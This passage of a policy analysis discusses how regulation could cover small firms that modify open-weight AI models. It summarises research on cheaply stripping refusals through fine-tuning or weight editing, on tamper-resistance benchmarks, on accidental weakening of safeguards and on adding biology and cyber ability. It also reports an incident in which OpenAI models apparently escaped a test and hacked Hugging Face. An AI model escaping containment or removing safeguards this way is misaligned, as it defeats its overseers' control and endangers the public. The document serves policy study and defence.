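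Chips without these features would stay in use for years. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, when governments set stricter standards for new production and tolerated a long transition. The comparison works for very large training runs, which need thousands of new chips, but not for someone modifying a model, who needs one old server.

People can also switch hosts. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* says that any company with servers can offer a published model, and names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among those that do. Competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing, so a host that pays for careful checks may lose customers to one that doesn't. A rule for all American hosts would remove that disadvantage within the United States, but customers could still use foreign hosts.

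Rules for hosts would work best for models the size of Kimi K3, because few people can run them on their own hardware. Anyone who has downloaded a model small enough for a desktop computer can run it without a host.

### Where export controls can still act

The United States already uses export controls to keep advanced technology from certain countries and companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that these controls can still work for open-weight models, but "only at the right chokepoints".

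A government can restrict a model more easily while its weights are still private. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply. The order nevertheless had an immediate effect, which no order could have had on weights that people had already downloaded.

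Export controls mostly don't cover published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on some closed models' weights. The LessWrong essay *The open-weight paradox* explains that the rule excluded any weights the developer had published. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. Stout adds that American export rules generally don't cover freely published software. The government can restrict exports to a foreign developer by putting it on the Entity List, but this doesn't stop an American from downloading the developer's model.

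Controls on a developer before publication would be more effective, but an article in Just Security argues that they would destroy open access by requiring developers to check who their users were. The article adds that export controls do little about domestic misuse.

The Manhattan Institute instead proposes a trade. Leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including model theft. Laboratories that accept this protection would commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had assessed the risks. The protection would not cover lawsuits over harm.

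The twelve-person company would gain a steady supply of tested American base models. It could still choose an untested foreign one, and the proposal, as summarized, would not require it to test its own changes. The trade's effect on risk depends partly on whether the evaluators test each model with its safeguards removed.

### Liability after harm

Liability leaves companies to decide which precautions are worth the cost. Williams and colleagues explain that ordinary negligence law already requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. They think modifiers may foresee some risks more easily than the original developers, especially when they adapt a model for a particular field. But victims may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model, and courts develop new rules slowly.

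Gomes's survey of possible controls assigns product liability to those who deploy modified models, under the European Union's new strict liability directive. The directive covers software, and a claimant must prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but need not prove carelessness. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. The twelve-person company could therefore be liable in Europe for a defect it had introduced, whatever its size. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

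However, the directive compensates individuals for harms such as injury and property damage. It doesn't cover most of the losses a business or government would suffer in a large cyberattack. The company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 each year that its model contributes to $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year. If the company could pay at most $3 million before going bankrupt, its expected loss is only $30 a year, so it has almost no financial reason to spend $2,000 on a screening test.

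Making the host liable as well would bring in a company with more money. A large cloud provider facing most of that $10,000 might require test results or charge more for models without them. It could also refuse all small modifiers, including the harmless ones, because they weren't worth the trouble.

### Whether published weights are speech

In the United States, a law that stops people from publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

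The best argument that the First Amendment protects model weights comes from older cases about software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also learn from studying published weights. But people don't read weights as explanations the way programmers read source code, and most download them to run the model. Even if weights are protected, courts generally give the government more room to regulate what software does than the ideas it expresses.

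A requirement to get approval before publishing is the most vulnerable of these proposals to legal challenge, because American courts are especially suspicious of permits for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that film censors must decide quickly and prove their case, and that a court must promptly review the decision. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaves the decision to a judge, looks easier to defend on these grounds than a licence that an official could withhold.

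Duties on companies that sell access to models are probably safer from legal challenge, because they regulate a service. Liability for harm also doesn't require anyone to get permission to publish, though a court could still object if the liability were so broad that nobody dared to.

### When the base model is Chinese

The twelve-person company would probably start from a Chinese model. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, says most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Larger start-ups use them too. PBS reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged building its latest product on a model from Moonshot.

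If the original developer is in China, an American or European regulator can't rely on it to do the testing. The EU would struggle to collect an AI Act fine from a company with no assets in Europe. In the United States, the company's usual base model is below the state thresholds. The White House framework doesn't fill the gap, because it states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

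China has its own rules. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping called in July for both openness and "controllability", and argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) says Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. These controls could stop a company from getting the next version of a model but wouldn't affect the copy it already has.

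The test that Williams and colleagues suggest for modifiers also has a weakness when the original model is Chinese. Under their test, a modifier has duties only if the original model is already regulated. If an American law applied only to American developers, a company could remove every refusal from a Chinese model and have no duties, while a competitor that did the same to an American model would have to register. Lawmakers could fix this by also placing duties on modifiers when the original model would have been covered if an American company had trained it.

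The US government can regulate American companies that host models, even when the models are foreign. Axios reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered an order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breaches. Officials considered restrictions again after Kimi K3 came out. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that after the industry protested, the administration turned to making American models more competitive.

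The effect of such an order on the twelve-person company would depend on who counted as the host. If the cloud provider did, the company might have to pay more or find another base model. If the company itself did, because it runs the model on a rented server, a business with $3 million in revenue would be guaranteeing the security of a model whose training it never saw.

A ban on downloading would be harder to defend. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks it may not be lawful, and notes that the limits Congress has passed apply to government purchases. Stout points to an exemption for "informational materials" in the emergency-powers law that a president would probably use. Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. The company could lose the chance to sell to the Pentagon and still serve other customers.

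Public testing of the important Chinese models, with their safeguards removed, would be more practical. A rule could then require anyone selling access to a model that failed, including the twelve-person company, to run a filter that met a set standard. The company wouldn't need to pay for biological tests or get help from the Chinese developer. But the rule would put a safety duty on a small firm, and it wouldn't cover people who ran the same model privately.

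## How cheaply can a small team remove safeguards or add dangerous abilities?

All of these proposals depend partly on how hard it is to change a model after downloading it. If only a large laboratory could remove a model's safeguards or teach it something dangerous, the law could safely ignore the twelve-person company. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly removed models' refusals for a few hundred dollars or less, and have found that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens safeguards by accident. Adding dangerous skills that a model lacks seems harder. OpenAI assumed a computing budget of at least $1 million when it tried this on its own open-weight model, and it is much less clear what a small team could do on a smaller budget.

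A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to. Removing the refusal exposes whatever the model learned in its original training, so the danger depends mostly on the original model. How much knowledge or skill a team can add depends on its data, money and expertise. A law written to address one kind of change could easily miss the other.

### Removing refusals on purpose

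In October 2023 Xiangyu Qi and others reported that they had removed the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of a few dollars (recounted by Adam Hadley in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel, 2026). GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through a paid service. The same month Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and cut its refusal rate to about 1%. They used a low-rank adapter on a single graphics card.

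Closed models therefore have this weakness too. Gomes points out that it affects any model whose developer offers fine-tuning, including most commercial models. But those developers can still monitor their customers, and Toh and Jain note that removing safeguards is far cheaper when the weights are public.

Those models are now obsolete, and their safeguards were fairly simple. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on newer models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters. They used both fine-tuning, with as few as 51 harmful examples, and direct editing of the weights, which needs no training.

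They measured how many dangerous requests each model answered (its compliance) and how well it did on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. The questions on that test are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. Multiplying the two gives a rough score:

effective dangerous ability = accuracy × compliance

The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's score before and after someone removes its safeguards. Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed the models' accuracy, which means that Meta's safety training had mostly taught them to refuse requests they could answer. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% at 1 billion parameters to about 85% at 405 billion.

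Suppose both of those models go from 5% compliance to 95%. The small one's score rises from about 0.03 to 0.52, and the large one's from 0.04 to 0.81. A regulator who tested only the released versions would find the two about equally safe, and would not see that the large one is much more dangerous once someone removes its safeguards.

The true difference may be larger. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of the same test. The smallest Llama model's 55% is not far above that, so its score probably overstates its knowledge. But the formula also assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, which may make models of every size look more dangerous than they are. Dombrowski and colleagues also covered only two families of models.

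One of the two methods for removing safeguards lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the larger models lost less. The other method had little effect on quality.

The toolkit works on models of up to about 300 billion parameters, the size of the twelve-person company's model, on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. At the $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the server would cost $768 a day.

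Removing safeguards from larger models doesn't seem to cost much more. In April 2026 researchers evaluated Kimi K2.5, a successor to Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2, and judged that it was about as capable as GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas open to misuse. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a secondary account of that work, an expert cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with under $500 of computing and about ten hours' work. At $100 an hour, the expert's time would cost more than the computing. A company without such an expert would have to hire one or learn how to do the work.

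In his CTC Sentinel article, Hadley is more cautious about the largest models. He says removing refusals gets harder as models grow and can make them perform worse. When he wrote in July 2026, nobody outside Moonshot could say how Kimi K3 would respond to attempts to remove its refusals.

The twelve-person company may not need to do any of this work. Hadley reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that the modified copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals. His organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, included two such copies in a test of how 27 models respond to requests for help with terrorism. The two copies complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, only 57% of responses were full refusals, so many of the intact safeguards were weak too.

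The test that Williams and colleagues suggest covers modifiers who knowingly alter a model's safeguards or have other reason to expect an unacceptable risk. This leaves a gap, because copies with the safeguards already removed are easy to get. A company that downloads one and trains it on insurance letters has not altered any safeguards itself. A regulator could argue that the company had reason to expect a risk, but a clearer rule would compare the company's product with the original developer's release instead of with the copy it downloaded.

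### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of training methods meant to make refusals survive later changes to a model. In their own tests, models often withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights). But when other people run the tests, the best defences last only several hundred steps, according to one review. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites that review as the reason for building a common test.

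Researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which already had a published defence. For each combination of model and tampering method, they tried 40 settings, as a determined attacker might. They then scored the models' responses to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the models complied.

An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This condition matters because it is easy to make a model that agrees to every request but is no longer useful. Without it, the general test score of one model with 8 billion parameters fell from 59% to 18%.

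Each of the 21 models had at least one weakness that pushed its harmfulness score above 0.74. The worst scores for the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were between 0.86 and 0.90. Preliminary tests on models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so larger size alone offered no protection.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models each. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One defence, TAR, lowered the average score after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model but did not lower it on the other two. The version that TAR's inventors released did somewhat better, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But that model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, so few customers would want it.

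Some defences are also designed on the assumption that an attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attackers' success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96% with cheap, well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning.

The defences did better against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of the examples harmful. After some adjustment, a defence called Booster cut one model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Someone trying to remove safeguards would not limit the attack this way, but the test resembles a company briefly fine-tuning a model on data that contains a few harmful examples nobody noticed. Defences that fail against a determined attacker might still be worth having for people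 who weaken safeguards by accident.

### Weakening safeguards by accident

A company can weaken a model's safeguards even by fine-tuning it on harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two collections of everyday questions and answers. Each collection had about 14,600 pairs and no safety-related questions. The researchers tested the models with 440 unsafe requests, which ranged from hate speech to help with crimes. After training on either collection, both models fulfilled substantially more of these requests than before.

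To find out why, the researchers trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its safeguards weakened far less. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from new material rather than from fine-tuning itself. This is a problem for companies, because they usually fine-tune a model to add new material.

The size of the effect is also hard to predict. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, one model fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and another 82%. Even a single model gave different results when they tested it several times.

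This affects the cheap screening test described earlier, which allows a copy to refuse up to 50 fewer of 1,000 harmful requests than the original. A nine-percentage-point difference is 90 requests. A company would therefore have to screen the exact copy it planned to sell, because another copy trained on the same data might pass when this one would fail. The company would also be wise to run the test more than once.

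Other researchers have found the same thing in larger models. Qi and others, who removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards on purpose, also weakened them by accident when they trained the model on general-purpose data. Fraser and colleagues mention a case in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code.

These are all laboratory results. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead tested models that people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and shared on Hugging Face, comparing each with the original developer's version on a 100-point safety scale. Eight altered versions of Llama 3.2 1B were 4.9 points less safe on average. Four altered versions of a small Qwen model were 0.7 points safer, but much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

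The sample is too small and unrepresentative to support broad conclusions about fine-tuned models. Han and Takahashi started from about 2,700 altered models and favoured those with good documentation, whose makers may be more careful than most. They also deliberately included some unsafe ones, such as a model whose maker had removed its refusals. One of the eight Llama models is the original from before Meta trained it to follow instructions, not a fine-tuned version. It had the largest loss, 17.5 points. Without it, the average loss for the Llama models is 3.1 points.

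The variation between models is more informative than the averages. An altered Qwen model for writing code lost 13 points on safety, while another, built to call other software, gained 18. Nobody could have predicted these changes from the models' purposes. This is further evidence that any exemption should depend on a screening test rather than the subject of the training data.

Accidental weakening of safeguards matters most for small firms that obey the law. Someone who removes a model's safeguards on purpose knows what the result will do and may well ignore any rule. The twelve-person company with its insurance letters doesn't know that its model's safeguards have weakened. The original developer tested a different version, and the company probably has no safety staff to test the new one. If the law exempts the company, nothing prompts it to check whether the safeguards still work.

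Such a company would probably cooperate if somebody told it to check. The check is cheap (about $2,000 in the earlier illustration), and the repair may be cheap too. Han and Takahashi made a small add-on from the original model's own safety behaviour and attached it to the altered copies. It raised the Llama models' safety by about 8.5 points on average, more than they had lost. For models of this size, extracting the add-on took one or two minutes on a single older chip and required no retraining. The add-on had worse side effects on the Qwen models. It is also unlikely to stop anyone who holds the weights, because they can detach it, but users can't do that if the company keeps the model on its own server.

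Weakening a model's refusals does little harm if the model can't provide dangerous information. Most of the evidence on accidental weakening comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which contain less knowledge than the models that worry regulators. A screening duty would be easier to justify for a company that starts from a model like Kimi K3 than for one that starts from a model small enough to run on a laptop.

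### Adding dangerous ability

OpenAI made an unusually thorough attempt to find out what fine-tuning can add before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the larger version of the model as dangerous as they could in biology and in cybersecurity. (Hadley writes that he knows of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind, but this one fits his description fairly well.)

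The researchers imagined an attacker who couldn't train such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. The attacker would have strong technical skills, good software, the ability to gather specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The researchers used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it does well.

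The researchers first cut gpt-oss's refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser to answer them. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they wrote extra training material for that. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

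The biology scores rose substantially. The released model refused to answer written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, so it scored zero, while the altered model did better than human experts. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, despite the extra material. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest, and the two scored about the same on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats.

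The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps together, the altered model solved nothing without hints. The original had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking. For example, the model managed its time badly and dropped promising approaches too soon.

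For the twelve-person company, $1 million would be a third of a year's revenue. Few firms in that position would spend it on making a model more dangerous. A start-up with rich investors could afford it, and a small team may also have the expertise, since some consist almost entirely of people with doctorates. But OpenAI's researchers also had a refined training system and specialist data that hardly any small team could match.

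However, a small team could probably get a good part of the gain in biology for a tiny fraction of the budget. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of that gain to removing the refusals and to the browsing tool. Removing refusals is cheap, and OpenAI had already taught the released model to use a browser. The paper gives no scores for smaller budgets, so it is harder to say what the rest of the money added.

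The gpt-oss result also appears to conflict with the study by Davidson and others mentioned earlier, which found that many techniques applied after pre-training improved models more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. The results can both be true if the original developer has already used the best of those techniques. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extensive training of this kind before release, which left less for anyone else to gain. Someone modifying a model released with little further training would have more room to improve it.

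OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated the danger. Their training data was limited, their tools were basic, and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A team that specialised in one kind of attack might have done better.

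A small team may also be able to get some of the expertise from another model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) describes how open-weight models can gain chemistry ability from a more capable closed model despite its safeguards.

The findings on gpt-oss also cover only one model, from the summer of 2025, and downloadable models have improved a great deal since. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on different simulated networks, so the scores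 aren't directly comparable, but gpt-oss could not finish any of them without hints.

Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations, so someone who wanted a model for hacking would hardly need to remove its refusals or add skills. As downloadable models improve, the cost of adding ability matters less because they already have more of it. The same may be happening in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help beginners develop biological weapons. If open-weight models keep trailing the leading ones by only a few months, anyone who modifies them will get the same level of ability for free, with safeguards they can remove.

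The evidence that removing safeguards is cheap is therefore stronger than the evidence that adding dangerous abilities is expensive. Several independent groups have removed refusals cheaply from many models over three years. Far fewer experiments support the second claim, and the most ambitious of them used a model that is now well behind the best available. A law that assumed small firms could not add dangerous abilities would depend on the weaker evidence.

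### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals can't expose dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had removed documents that touched on knowledge related to biological threats.

The filter worked in up to two stages. A keyword list flagged suspect documents, and a small AI model then sorted those into ones to keep and ones to drop. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training run. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation for training. It ran for a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $11,500 at $4 per chip-hour.

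The *Deep Ignorance* models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on tests of general knowledge, but scored no better than chance on a version of the biology test that makes it harder to guess from the wording of the choices. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $136 at the same hourly rate.

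That is good evidence against a cheap attack, but it doesn't show what an expensive one could do. The fine-tuning used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and someone with the budget OpenAI assumed could train for far longer. The models were also small and hadn't been trained to work as chatbots, and the test measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to create one.

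Filtering has a more basic weakness, because a person can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was included with the question. Circuit breaking, a second defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped against this. But every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the summary.

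O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may not add much. This is reassuring for questions about a single summary, but less so for a stronger model that can search fifty papers and combine what it finds.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that performs about as well in general and was trained on more of this text. They found no sign that gpt-oss knew less biology. Perhaps a large model can still learn plenty from half the text on a subject, and only near-complete removal works. Large models may also be able to work out much of what the filter removed. Hossain and colleagues didn't test filtered models, so their results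 don't settle this either.

Filtering probably works better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove a good deal of specialist virology without making the model worse at anything most customers want. Developers could remove much less of the knowledge used in cyberattacks, because the same knowledge is needed to write and repair software, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

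Only the upstream developer can filter the original training data, because the twelve-person company never sees that data and couldn't afford to retrain the model. This is one of the better arguments for placing duties upstream. A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a model can add a filter for a small fraction of that cost, and every copy of the model keeps the protection. Filtering would also simplify the company's position. If the base model has never learned the dangerous material, and testers have confirmed this with the refusals removed, training it on insurance letters should not create a biological risk. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back. However, a company that trains the same model on virology papers is putting back some of what the filter removed.

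## Do revenue, computation or capability tests pick out the dangerous models?

A company that retrains a filtered model on virology papers may make it dangerous with no increase in revenue and almost none in the total computation used to train it. Only testing the new version would reveal the difference. A legal measure can err by missing such a model, or by catching a harmless one and putting its owner to needless expense.

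Revenue, computation and capability tests all miss some dangerous models and catch some harmless ones. Computation is a much poorer guide than it was, because developers have learned to get more capability from less of it. Capability tests measure the danger most directly, but their results depend on how hard the tester tries.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. AI developers usually keep such figures secret, and Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another founder, made the same disclosure on X that day. He clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,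 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, had earlier reported hearing from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). A year and a half later, most of those later models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. A commenter on the LessWrong post guesses that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's SB 53 because of those models. But the law's transparency reports cover only frontier models, so Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP without any legal duty to report on it, however capable it was. (In practice the company publishes long reports on its models anyway.)

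A developer that trained as efficiently as Anthropic could also publish an open-weight model close to the frontier while staying under 10^26 FLOP. Nearly everyone who altered the model would stay under that threshold too.

Kaplan's remark about public estimates also weakens one argument for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check the compute figure afterwards. Outsiders can check it fairly well when a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, as many open-weight developers do. They mostly have to guess for closed models, and their estimates for Claude were wrong.

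IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's post, reports that he thinks computation tracks the frontier less closely than people expected, and that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He expects the 10^25 FLOP threshold that Anthropic now favours to affect his own company more than most others, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Even that threshold might not remain useful for long. Anthropic disclosed that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP.

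### What happened at Hugging Face

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, outside regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test and hacked the site. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in the state's view, the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

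Computation may not have been the reason. SB 53 requires a report only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and the event was a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a site that stores files is unlikely to have injured anyone. The phrase "reporting threshold" fits this test of harm at least as well as the test of computation. McCandlish may know that the models were below 10^26 FLOP, or he may have confused the two conditions.

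A lower compute threshold would help if the models were too small for the law to cover, but if the harm was too small to require a report, the next such break-in would go unreported even if the state lowered the threshold to zero.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that the governor should have accepted the earlier bill. But SB 1047 also had a computation threshold of 10^26 operations, plus a minimum training cost. If the computation threshold kept the Hugging Face incident outside SB 53, SB 1047 would not have covered the incident either.

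OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, so no size exemption played a part. The incident is evidence that a threshold can miss a very large company, but it provides little evidence about small ones.

California officials have since recommended broader rules. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces proposals to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Read literally, that phrase includes the twelve-person company, but legislators would have to specify in a bill whether the standards apply to firms that small.

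### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. From this they estimated that algorithmic efficiency, meaning the ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation, improves about sixfold a year. If an ability takes C FLOP to reach now, then after t years:

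computation needed = C / 6^t

An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 1.7×10^25 in a year and 2.8×10^24 in two years. The computation needed would drop below the European threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. At the price per operation of the Hermes 4 fine-tune, the final training run would cost $210 million now, $35 million in a year and $6 million in two years. After three years it would cost about $1 million, a third of the twelve-person company's yearly revenue, even if chips got no cheaper.

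A company of that size probably couldn't count on the whole sixfold gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers who measure progress at the frontier would then overstate the gain for a developer with a small budget.

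Some direct evidence suggests slower progress at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and data publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. They looked only at pre-training and scored the models on fairly easy questions, so this probably understates overall progress. But the figure does reflect methods and data that a company without secret methods could have used.

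The table shows what these rates, and the doubling every nine months cited earlier, would do to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now.

| Gain in efficiency per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |
| 2.5-fold (doubling every nine months) | 4.0×10^25 | 1.6×10^25 | 6.3×10^24 |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han, small models) | 5.3×10^25 | 2.8×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 |

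At any of the three rates, a fixed 10^26 threshold would become ineffective within a year. A legislature would have to lower it further at the higher rates, and after three years the thresholds required at the highest and lowest rates would differ by a factor of more than 30.

A law could lower its threshold automatically, say by a set percentage each year, but the pace of progress varies. OpenAI recently published the pre-training loss of 13 of its models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. Some of the acceleration may come from larger training runs rather than better methods, but a schedule that looked sensible in 2025 might already be badly wrong.

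### Pressure to raise the line

As computing gets cheaper, more models cross any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would be above the European 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from a similar projection that regulators will have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models grow. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when better models appear. If the law is meant to cover models with that ability, the threshold has to fall, and the number of models above it will grow faster than Kumar and Manning expect. Cyberattacks may be an exception, because defenders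 can use newer models to repair software before attackers exploit it with older ones.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. This suits a law about frontier models but is wrong for one about biological weapons.

Meta trained the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with 3.8×10^25 FLOP. About a year later, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, also open-weight, with 3×10^24 FLOP, roughly a thirteenth as much. Kimi K2 does better on most tests, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers the weaker model and misses the stronger one. The European Commission could still designate Kimi K2 as having systemic risk, but it would be relying on its own judgement rather than the computation figure.

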